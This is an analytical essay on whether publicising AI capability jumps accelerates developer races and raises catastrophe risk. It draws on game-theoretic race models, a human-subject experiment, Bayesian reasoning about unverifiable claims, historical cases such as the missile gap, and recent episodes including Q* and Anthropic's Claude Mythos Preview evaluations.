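The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team can just match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. At μ = 5 it cannot come close. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, with e = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

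| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Two teams, μ = 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| Five teams, μ = 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

With two teams, making capabilities public lowers the risk by 14 percentage points when μ is 1 but more than triples it when μ is 5. The effect reverses because teams are careless when their own capability is low if capabilities are private, but when they are close to their rival if capabilities are public.

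At μ = 5 with private capabilities, a disaster is possible only if the winner's capability is below 1.5, which means both teams must be below 1.5. This happens in 9 per cent of races (0.3 × 0.3). The average risk in those races is one in three, so the overall risk is 3 per cent. With public capabilities, a disaster is possible whenever the gap between the teams is less than 0.5, however strong they are. This happens in 19 per cent of races, and the average risk in them is about 51 per cent.

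At μ = 1 no team is strong enough to feel secure, so every race carries some risk when capabilities are private. When capabilities are public, the teams see a gap of 0.5 or more in a quarter of races, and the leader then takes every precaution. In the other three-quarters the average risk is 55.6 per cent, the same as the average across all races when capabilities are private. The risk curves for public and private capabilities cross at μ = 5/3, where both are at 27 per cent.

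The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The paper's formulas don't support such a general claim, and its discussion acknowledges that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are low. In a two-team race, public information is never safer at maximum enmity (e = 1), but at any lower enmity it is safer if μ is small enough.

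Nobody has measured μ for today's developers. If safety work takes up a small share of a laboratory's staff and computing power, abandoning it would add little to performance, which suggests a high μ. But among companies that release equally good models within weeks of one another, a month of testing can decide who is first, which suggests a lower μ. The number of competitors matters too. At μ = 5, going from two teams to five more than doubles the risk when capabilities are public but lowers it when they are private, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts it towards speed.

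These figures are averages, but the researcher with the surprising mathematics score is in one particular race. Suppose that μ is 5, her laboratory's capability is 4 and its rival's is 3.8. If neither laboratory knows the other's capability, both take every precaution. If both capabilities become public, the gap of 0.2 reduces the leader's safety to 0.4. But if the rival's capability is only 3, making both capabilities public does no harm, because the rival cannot win even by dropping every precaution.

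In this model, the dangerous news is that two developers are nearly level. Publishing a jump by the leading laboratory would calm the race or leave it unchanged, because the jump widens the gap. A jump by the second-placed laboratory would be dangerous to publish if it closed the gap. The argument for withholding is the same whichever laboratory made the jump.

### When the better developer can still lose

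Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They write about states racing for a military technology such as advanced AI, but otherwise keep the earlier set-up. In their model, a competitor with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

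exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1, the amount a team gains by giving up a tenth of full safety, wins about 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one from 2013.

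The change matters most when two rivals know they are exactly level. In the 2013 model, such rivals drop all precautions and disaster is certain. With some luck in the race, a rival that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by only mε/4. Each extra win is worth es, and the cut adds ε/2 to the risk of disaster, since the rival wins half the time. The gain equals the added risk at s = 2/(em). With e = 0.5, level rivals keep every precaution as long as m is 4 or less. Their safety falls to a half at m = 8 and to a fifth at m = 20.

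Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that risk generally rises with decisiveness, and that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous, because laggards who don't know they are hopelessly behind still cut corners. The extra danger from public information disappears when the race is perfectly decisive. For the same values of e and μ, the 2013 formulas for that case give a risk of 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

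It is hard to judge whether AI development is decisive enough to make publicity harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness where developers must search a wide space of ideas. Language models fit both descriptions because they have improved predictably with size, but a laboratory can miss a simple insight for years.

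Competitors' beliefs about m can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American scientists could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and the government then committed enormous sums. News that a larger model or a new training method works could have the same effect, because rivals would learn that more effort reliably produces more capability. The paper warns that hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk even if unfounded.

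They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A runner-up may test or release a powerful system too, as several AI developers now do. In this version, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. Risk rises with the loser's weight, mainly because each competitor bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. If winner and loser count equally, nobody knows any competitor's capability and e is 0.5, each competitor's safety is a quarter lower than when only the winner counts, unless safety reaches its maximum of 1.

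The historical examples in the paper support premise 2 better than premise 3. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority in the American satellite programme. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he pushed it forward, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. The paper presents the first case as a dangerous race and the second as a safer one, but it does not measure how carefully anyone worked.

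Two of their other cases show secrecy intensifying a race. American officials in the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. German physicists had made a mistake about carbon in 1940, and secrecy kept the Allies from learning how far it had set the Germans back.

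### What the models leave out

Both models assume that when capabilities are public, everyone knows them exactly. Nobody can exaggerate, make an honest mistake or stay silent, so the models do not cover unverified claims. They also compare a case where every competitor's capability is public with one where none is. A researcher who discloses one result reveals something about one laboratory, while the others' positions may stay hidden. Emery-Xu and his co-authors list voluntary disclosure and spying among the extensions they would like to see.

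These models cover only position information. A laggard that learns the leader has a capability of 4 does not become more capable as a result, whereas DeepMind and Google learned something from GPT-3 that they could use. The models leave out any harm from existence or method information, as well as the good that governments and outside experts could do with a disclosure.

The models also leave out time. Competitors in them can improve their performance only by giving up safety, so premises 2 and 3 become a single step. A real developer can also buy speed with money, and leaving this out makes the models' reassurance about large gaps less convincing. A laggard with fixed capability may have no hope of catching up, but one that can double its budget could, and news of a rival's jump may persuade its board to spend the money. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*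 reports that a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues finds larger gaps riskier when enmity is high and safer when it is low.

The race also happens only once, which rules out agreements to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain, as they do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

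A laboratory might hope that rivals would slow down if it also disclosed that its new system was dangerous. The 2013 model gives some support to this. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0, which makes its enmity (e) 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. If it learns that a disaster would be far worse, say −400, the difference between winning and losing becomes small compared with the difference between success and disaster. Enmity falls to 0.1, and both teams take more precautions.

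*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, a developer that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival causes one. The harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether the developer deploys or waits, so it doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. Tan concludes that even smaller disasters that serve as warnings would not stop the race. The two models differ over whether staying behind makes anyone safer. In the 2013 model it does, because the leader can then be more careful. Tan assumes that the rival is accelerating regardless, but notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that stable cooperation is possible when developers choose before the race begins. News of danger is therefore more likely to slow a rival that believes others will respond to its restraint.

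In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published capabilities results and still invested significantly in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. This is weak evidence against premise 3, because nobody knows what those laboratories would have spent on safety if their rivals had published less. The three researchers also caution against relying on any single model, including their own.

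### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

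The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The payoffs in the 90 per cent group show how hard restraint could be. In a race of the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only 6.8 each. But a player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would earn even less, 5.4 units.

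The experimenters recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Players chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions in the lowest-risk group and 56 per cent in each of the other two. Before collecting the data, the experimenters predicted that players facing a 90 per cent maximum risk would be more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and that a player's taste for gambling would affect the choice. The data supported neither prediction.

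The results about competition come from post hoc analyses. The clearest pattern is imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis adjusted for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the estimate was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again, possibly because people who habitually choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

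The experiment also cannot show the effect of disclosure, because players in every group saw their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Testing premise 2 or 3 would require hiding some of this information from one group. The danger was also different in kind from the one in the race models, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The stakes were a few pounds. Comparisons with the lowest-risk group are less reliable because the researchers added it later and recruited many more of its members from South Africa.

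The imitation result suggests that a rival may respond to a developer's caution as well as its position. Players saw both how far ahead the opponent was and how carefully the opponent was working, and the opponent's care better predicted what they did next. If companies behave similarly, news of a capability jump may be less harmful when it comes with credible evidence that the developer is still running its tests. The researchers warn, however, that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

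### Google after ChatGPT

Google changed its AI plans in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google had presented its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had given the public only very limited access to it. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. In April it announced that it was merging its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

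This is good evidence for premise 2. Google already had the staff, the chips and a similar model, but had been in no hurry to release it. Given the timing and the company's emergency measures, Google very likely would not have moved as fast without ChatGPT.

The evidence on safety is more mixed. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal Google presentation that proposed a "green lane" for faster ethics reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI. In April Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard before its launch had found it gave dangerous advice, and that Google had overruled an internal risk evaluation which concluded that Bard was not ready. Google said it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles. It had also given Bard to outside testers before opening it more widely.

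If the press accounts are accurate, Google accepted more risk to move faster, as expected under premise 3. But no public record shows which tests it would have run on a slower schedule, or whether the shorter reviews missed anything that longer ones would have caught. The risk was that a chatbot would give bad answers, which Google could correct after release. A company that relaxes its standards for that kind of product might not do so for a system it believed could cause a catastrophe.

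ChatGPT was also very different news from a researcher's report of a surprising score. Google learned little from it about what language models could do, but learned that the public wanted such a product and that the product might threaten its search business. In the race models' terms, this raised Google's enmity, or how much a team loses if another team wins, which those models treat as fixed. With two teams, μ = 1 and public capabilities, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the chance of disaster from 42 to 63 per cent, a larger change than making private capabilities public produces in any row of the table above.

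The case is therefore evidence about product launches more than about disclosure. If OpenAI had kept all its research results secret until it released ChatGPT, Google would probably have reacted much the same way. Keeping an internal model secret can delay such a reaction, but only until the developer starts to sell it.

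## Claims that outsiders cannot check

Real announcements rarely give competitors the exact knowledge that the race models assume. When a developer claims a capability jump in an internal model, rivals cannot query the model, and most of the people who could confirm the claim work for the developer. Rivals may then speed up in response to a jump that never happened, or a government may ignore a warning that was true. The likelihood of each mistake depends on how often developers falsely claim a jump and how sure rivals and governments need to be before they act.

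### How far to believe an announcement

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a leading laboratory has made a real capability jump. If it has, it announces one 90 per cent of the time. If it hasn't, it still announces one 30 per cent of the time, because of a bug in the grading script, test problems that leaked into the training data, or a wish to impress investors. In 1,000 such cases, the 100 real jumps lead to 90 announcements and the other 900 cases lead to 270. Only 90 of the 360 announcements are true, or 25 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

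P(real, given an announcement) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25.

These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how often laboratories announce jumps they haven't made.

A rival may accelerate in response to a claim that it thinks is probably false. Suppose an emergency programme would cost the rival $1 billion and save it $5 billion in lost business if the jump were real. The programme is worth starting if the chance of a real jump is above 20 per cent. If the announcement raises the rival's estimate of that chance from 10 to 25 per cent, the programme goes from an expected loss of $500 million to an expected gain of $250 million. The rival then starts it, despite believing there is a 75 per cent chance that the claim is false.

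A government may need more certainty than a rival developer before it acts, because a measure such as halting releases across the industry is expensive and hard to defend if the alarm turns out to be false. If the government acts only when it thinks a claim is more than 50 per cent likely to be true, it does nothing at 25 per cent while the rival speeds up. An unverified claim can therefore cause the acceleration described in premise 2 without producing much of the benefit that premise 5 weighs against it.

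Listeners also start from different beliefs. A rival whose own experiments also suggest a jump might have put its chance at 30 per cent before the announcement, which by the same calculation would raise that estimate to 56 per cent. The developers best able to use the news may be the easiest to convince.

Now suppose that a third-party evaluator checks results before laboratories announce them, and that this cuts the rate of false announcements from 30 to 5 per cent. (Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed ways to check claims without unrestricted access to a model.) The 900 cases without a jump now lead to only 45 announcements, so 90 out of 135 are true, or 67 per cent. That is enough for the government to act. But the rival's average gain from its emergency programme also rises, from $250 million to about $2.3 billion, which could justify a much larger programme. Verification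 makes the warning more credible and also gives the rival more reason to compete, because both effects depend on how likely the claim is to be true.

Verification also reduces the number of needless races. Without checks, the rival in this example starts 360 emergency programmes in 1,000 cases, 270 of them when there was no real jump. With checks it starts 135, of which 45 are needless. The 90 races over real jumps still happen and may be more intense. Someone who mainly fears false alarms should therefore favour checking, but the case for making the results public is weaker if the main concern is races over real jumps.

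If careful laboratories generally followed the argument for withholding, announcements would become less informative. Suppose they announced only 30 per cent of real jumps, while false announcements were still made in 30 per cent of cases without a jump. The chance of a real jump would then be 10 per cent both before and after an announcement. A laboratory that wanted to warn the public would have trouble getting anyone to listen.

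### The feared German bomb

During the Second World War, American physicists raced against a German bomb that Germany had never claimed to have. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, American fears peaked in mid-1942, as the physicists became convinced that they could build a bomb themselves. That June, Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due to be ready.

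Compton had no access to intelligence on German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues and might have started earlier. This was a reasonable guess at the time, since the two programmes were at a similar stage, but it also supported the faster American effort he wanted. A laboratory with a surprising new result could similarly take its own success as a sign that its rivals have probably succeeded too.

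The Germans made the opposite mistake, judging that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* dates their decision to the end of 1942 at the latest. After that they kept up a modest research programme while the Americans built factories.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. The British had a source inside Germany, could easily account for the movements of its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he refused to treat this conclusion as final while definite possibilities remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific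 leader of a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe, reported that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. He had inspected documents and laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the following spring.

In terms of the Bayesian example, Groves would act on a near-zero probability of a German bomb because he thought one would be so terrible. British intelligence lowered his estimate, but not enough to change what he did. Wellerstein also thinks the remaining doubt was convenient for Groves, who could use it to justify nearly anything. Good intelligence was not enough to slow the project, although Compton had needed none to argue for speeding it up. By late 1944 even the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target, but only Joseph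 Rotblat left.

Rivals may still fear a claimed capability jump after the laboratory withdraws the claim. If the withdrawal comes a month after the announcement, they may already have hired staff and ordered computers, and they may suspect that the withdrawal is a trick.

### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" began with a true announcement. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS reported the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the first two Sputnik satellites followed in October and November. American intelligence agencies could check little of this. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) acknowledged that, when the agencies judged the first two test flights, their only information on range and accuracy had come from Soviet statements and the length of the test range. They believed TASS partly because of an informal estimate of how often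 such announcements were false, since earlier Soviet statements of this type had generally rested on real performance or assured capability.

The agencies then projected the size of a future missile force from four launches, two of which had carried satellites. They expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence objected that the earlier launches had mainly tested satellite vehicles and that the real ICBM test programme had not yet begun.

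| When the agencies made the estimate | Date it applied to | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1958 to mid-1959 | up to 10 |
| December 1957 | mid-1959 to mid-1960 | 100 |
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 |
| In force in early 1960 | mid-1960 | 35 on launchers |
| In force in early 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 on launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
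| September 1961, Air Force dissent | mid-1961 | about 50 launchers |

The Soviet Union had only four in place by mid-1960, according to a history on the website Weapons and Warfare, and still had four in 1961.

The missile had flown, as TASS reported, but it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September 1961 estimate, in which the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. The Americans had correctly learned from the announcement that the missile existed, but they drew a badly wrong conclusion from it about the Soviet position. A laboratory that truthfully reports one extraordinary score could cause the same error if its rivals assume that it can already run the model cheaply and on a large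 scale.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA-published study of the episode, attributes the belief in hundreds of Soviet missiles to effective Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis and deceptive Soviet announcements, as well as the real test flights. It reports that the apparent Soviet success led the United States to start or accelerate funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. This is strong evidence that a rival will speed up in response to claims it cannot check. The successful tests and satellites would probably have led to some of this spending by themselves, but the belief in hundreds of missiles depended on secrecy about how many there were.

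According to CIA (1975), agents, intercepted communications and photographs closed the information gap behind the controversy in late 1961, four years after the TASS announcement. Bird and Bird say the new estimate gave the government a basis for rationalising its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963, and exposed Khrushchev's bluff as the Berlin crisis peaked. In this case, unlike Groves's, evidence that the rival was behind did affect later decisions.

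It did not persuade everybody. The Air Force, which operated America's long-range missiles, still believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. One of its reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force, although a country that was bluffing would have behaved in much the same way.

### Warnings that look like manoeuvres

If a developer announces that its new system is dangerous as well as capable, its rivals have an extra reason for doubt, because exaggerating the danger could persuade them to slow down while the developer keeps its lead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

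The model produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap (hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed). Each laboratory fears losing its position in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings do not lead the laboratories to act together. Suppose both would be better off pausing together once the risk from the next model reached 20 per cent, but neither would pause alone below 60 per cent. If evidence convinced both that the risk was 40 per cent, neither would pause, because each would still expect to be overtaken. Disclosing the warning to a rival would then do little of the good that might justify it, unless an agreement or a regulator could make both laboratories stop together.

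The model also shows how a laboratory that selects evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in all the evidence it shares. The earlier Bayesian example can illustrate why. Suppose a test for dangerous capability detects a real jump 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the laboratory names one test in advance and it sounds the alarm, the chance of a real jump rises from 10 to 67 per cent. But suppose the laboratory ran ten independent tests and published only one that sounded the alarm. Without a real jump, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten is about 40 per cent, so a rival who suspects this selection should put the chance of a real jump at only about 22 per cent, even though the published result is the same.

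The remedy for selective reporting is to publish the results that showed nothing alarming along with those that did, or to announce which tests will count before running them. A laboratory that withholds some results for fear of helping competitors cannot easily do this, and outsiders may reasonably wonder whether the missing results would have weakened its claim.

According to the paper, a warning can reach its maximum credibility only if rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. A rival that close probably has a similar model, so it can believe the warning but would learn little else from the disclosure. A rival that is far behind might learn much more about what is possible, but it has less reason to trust the warning. It may accept that the system is powerful but dismiss the claim that it is dangerous.

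Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. In Tan's model, if a limited disaster makes developers expect greater harm, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival will speed up because it becomes more anxious to win. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when firms doubt their rivals' rationality, a race to disaster may occur in every equilibrium (stable combination of strategies) of the model.

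*Racing to Ruin* also considers a case in which systems remain dangerous after firms stop scaling them up. The race slows only if the next step adds enough danger. A severe but constant danger cannot stop it, because a firm that already faces a high risk has less of a future to protect. If this is right, a warning should describe how much more dangerous the next model would be than the present one. Saying only that AI is very dangerous could even make firms more reckless.

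### The reports about Q*

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had sent the company's board a letter before it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Two unnamed sources said the letter warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the warning to a project called Q*. One source said that, with enough computing power, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren, and that this had made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities.

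The Verge, a technology news site, soon reported that a person familiar with the matter denied that the board had received such a letter or that research progress had played a part in Altman's dismissal. A week later Altman, who had since been reinstated, called the story an "unfortunate leak" and declined to describe the work. His remark suggested that the project existed but did not show whether the model was dangerous.

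OpenAI had reported in March that GPT-4 solved 92 per cent of a standard set of school mathematics problems, so solving such problems was not impressive by itself. The new model's method might have mattered, for instance if it could check its own steps, but the reports did not describe it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed most of the talk about Q* as nonsense and said that nearly every leading laboratory was working on planning. If he was right, OpenAI's main rivals learned little from the leak beyond the project's name.

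In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning in a project called Strawberry, previously known as Q*. OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September, ten months after the first reports about Q*, and only then could outsiders test anything from the project. Reasoning models turned out to be an important advance, so people who had dismissed the whole story were mistaken. But the release of o1 did not support the much larger claim of a threat to humanity.

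There is no public evidence that a rival changed its plans because of the Q* leak. But the leak included no score or test that an evaluator could check, so it gave a government too little to act on. A researcher who fears that her laboratory has something dangerous would do better to record exactly what the model did and how she tested it. Once a vague version reaches the press, the company can decline to comment, and outsiders cannot judge who is right.

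### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too powerful to make widely available yet. The company was particularly alarmed by the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme to strengthen their defences before a wider release.

Anthropic had built the model, run the tests and stood to gain if people believed the results. Mint reported that the company had announced the day before that its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. It would pay the first $100 million of Glasswing's usage costs, but planned eventually to charge participants five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus. Sceptics could also point to OpenAI, which in 2019 called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released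 it later that year. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was OpenAI's research director at the time.

Some features of the announcement made it more credible than an ordinary boast. According to Mint, Anthropic said that Mythos had found serious flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. If this were false, the makers of that software could soon have exposed it. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published one without making the model commercially available. Other people can try to contradict each specific result in such a document.

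Glasswing's participants included Apple, the Linux Foundation, the security company CrowdStrike and Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Mint took this as a sign that the threat was credible. It was only modest evidence, because a company that can try a new tool on its own software at little cost has reason to join even if it thinks the claims are probably exaggerated. The $100 million was also a small expense for Anthropic, about a third of one per cent of its annualised revenue. Anthropic probably gave up more by holding its best model back from general sale.

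Better evidence came from a government evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

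Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI could therefore say that Mythos was able to attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

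In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes the Cooling Tower result to the version that Glasswing's participants had received in April. AISI's earlier results therefore probably came from a weaker version than the one those participants were using. Epoch AI thinks some people concluded that Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they relied on scores from an early version. An outside check is useful only if everyone knows which version the evaluator tested.

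Epoch AI also separated the two skills in Anthropic's claim. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. By this measure, Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

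The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools had.

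About nine weeks after the announcement, outsiders had thus confirmed one half of Anthropic's claim and left the other open. What they confirmed may also have been part of a faster trend. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster rate, and that it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

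The tests strengthened the warning, and AISI used them to urge organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. The tests also gave Anthropic's competitors a reliable measure of how far ahead it was, and scores to aim for. It is unknown whether any competitor sped up as a result. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as the Mythos announcement, too soon for the announcement to explain GPT-5.5's capabilities. The release dates of later models cannot show what their developers would have done if Anthropic had kept quiet.

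## The case for telling the public

Disclosing a capability jump may still be worthwhile even if it speeds up rivals, provided other people can do enough good with the information. Premise 5 is that they can't. Nobody has measured this benefit, so the dispute is about what governments, researchers and voters would do if they knew about the jump, and what a laboratory might do if they didn't know.

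### Christiano's argument about capabilities

In 2023 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued that sharing information about what existing AI systems can and can't do significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment. At about the same time, the centre's evaluation team, which later became METR, published a description of its work testing GPT-4 and Claude as agents, meaning language models set up to carry out a task in many steps. The team left out the transcripts and the details of how it had built the agents, but Christiano thought the team should eventually be much more open.

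He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, the results for particular agents and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He was even willing to share small improvements in agent design where they were hard to separate from the results. Some of this information is about methods, so he was defending the disclosure of more than the fact that a model can do something.

Christiano's main reason for disclosure was that people who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions. A developer decides how heavily to guard a model partly by estimating what a thief could do with it, so too low an estimate leads to weak security. Even a cautious developer can make this mistake, for instance by assuming that its model can't tell a test from real use. He thought governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and clear evidence also makes a reckless policy harder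 to defend. He believed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

He thought the harm was much smaller. The people most eager to build AI were already limited by shortages of chips and trained staff, so a little more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. They also worked with language models every day and knew them well, so published results would mainly inform outsiders. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. If sharing lowered a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, acceleration would, on this guess, add back only 0.2 to 0.4 of a point.

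These reasons apply better to released models than to internal ones. A rival's engineers could try GPT-4, but they have no experience of a model that another laboratory has kept private, so they may learn as much from news of a jump as a regulator does. DeepMind and Google seem to have learned a good deal this way from the GPT-3 paper. The benefit of disclosure may also be larger for an internal model, because the public has no other way to find out. At the lower end of Christiano's guess, the benefit of sharing would still equal the harm if the harm were five times what he supposed, but it is unknown whether news of a jump does more harm than that.

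Christiano also doubted that faster progress in 2023 would mean losing much time overall. He worried that developers would spend billions of dollars on larger models and neglect agents, so that a small investment could later produce a sudden improvement. Early work on agents would use up some of those easy gains. He guessed that bringing progress forward by one day would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. On those figures the two effects cancel out, because the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost. If the later slowdown were only a fifth of a day, the speed-up would do net harm.

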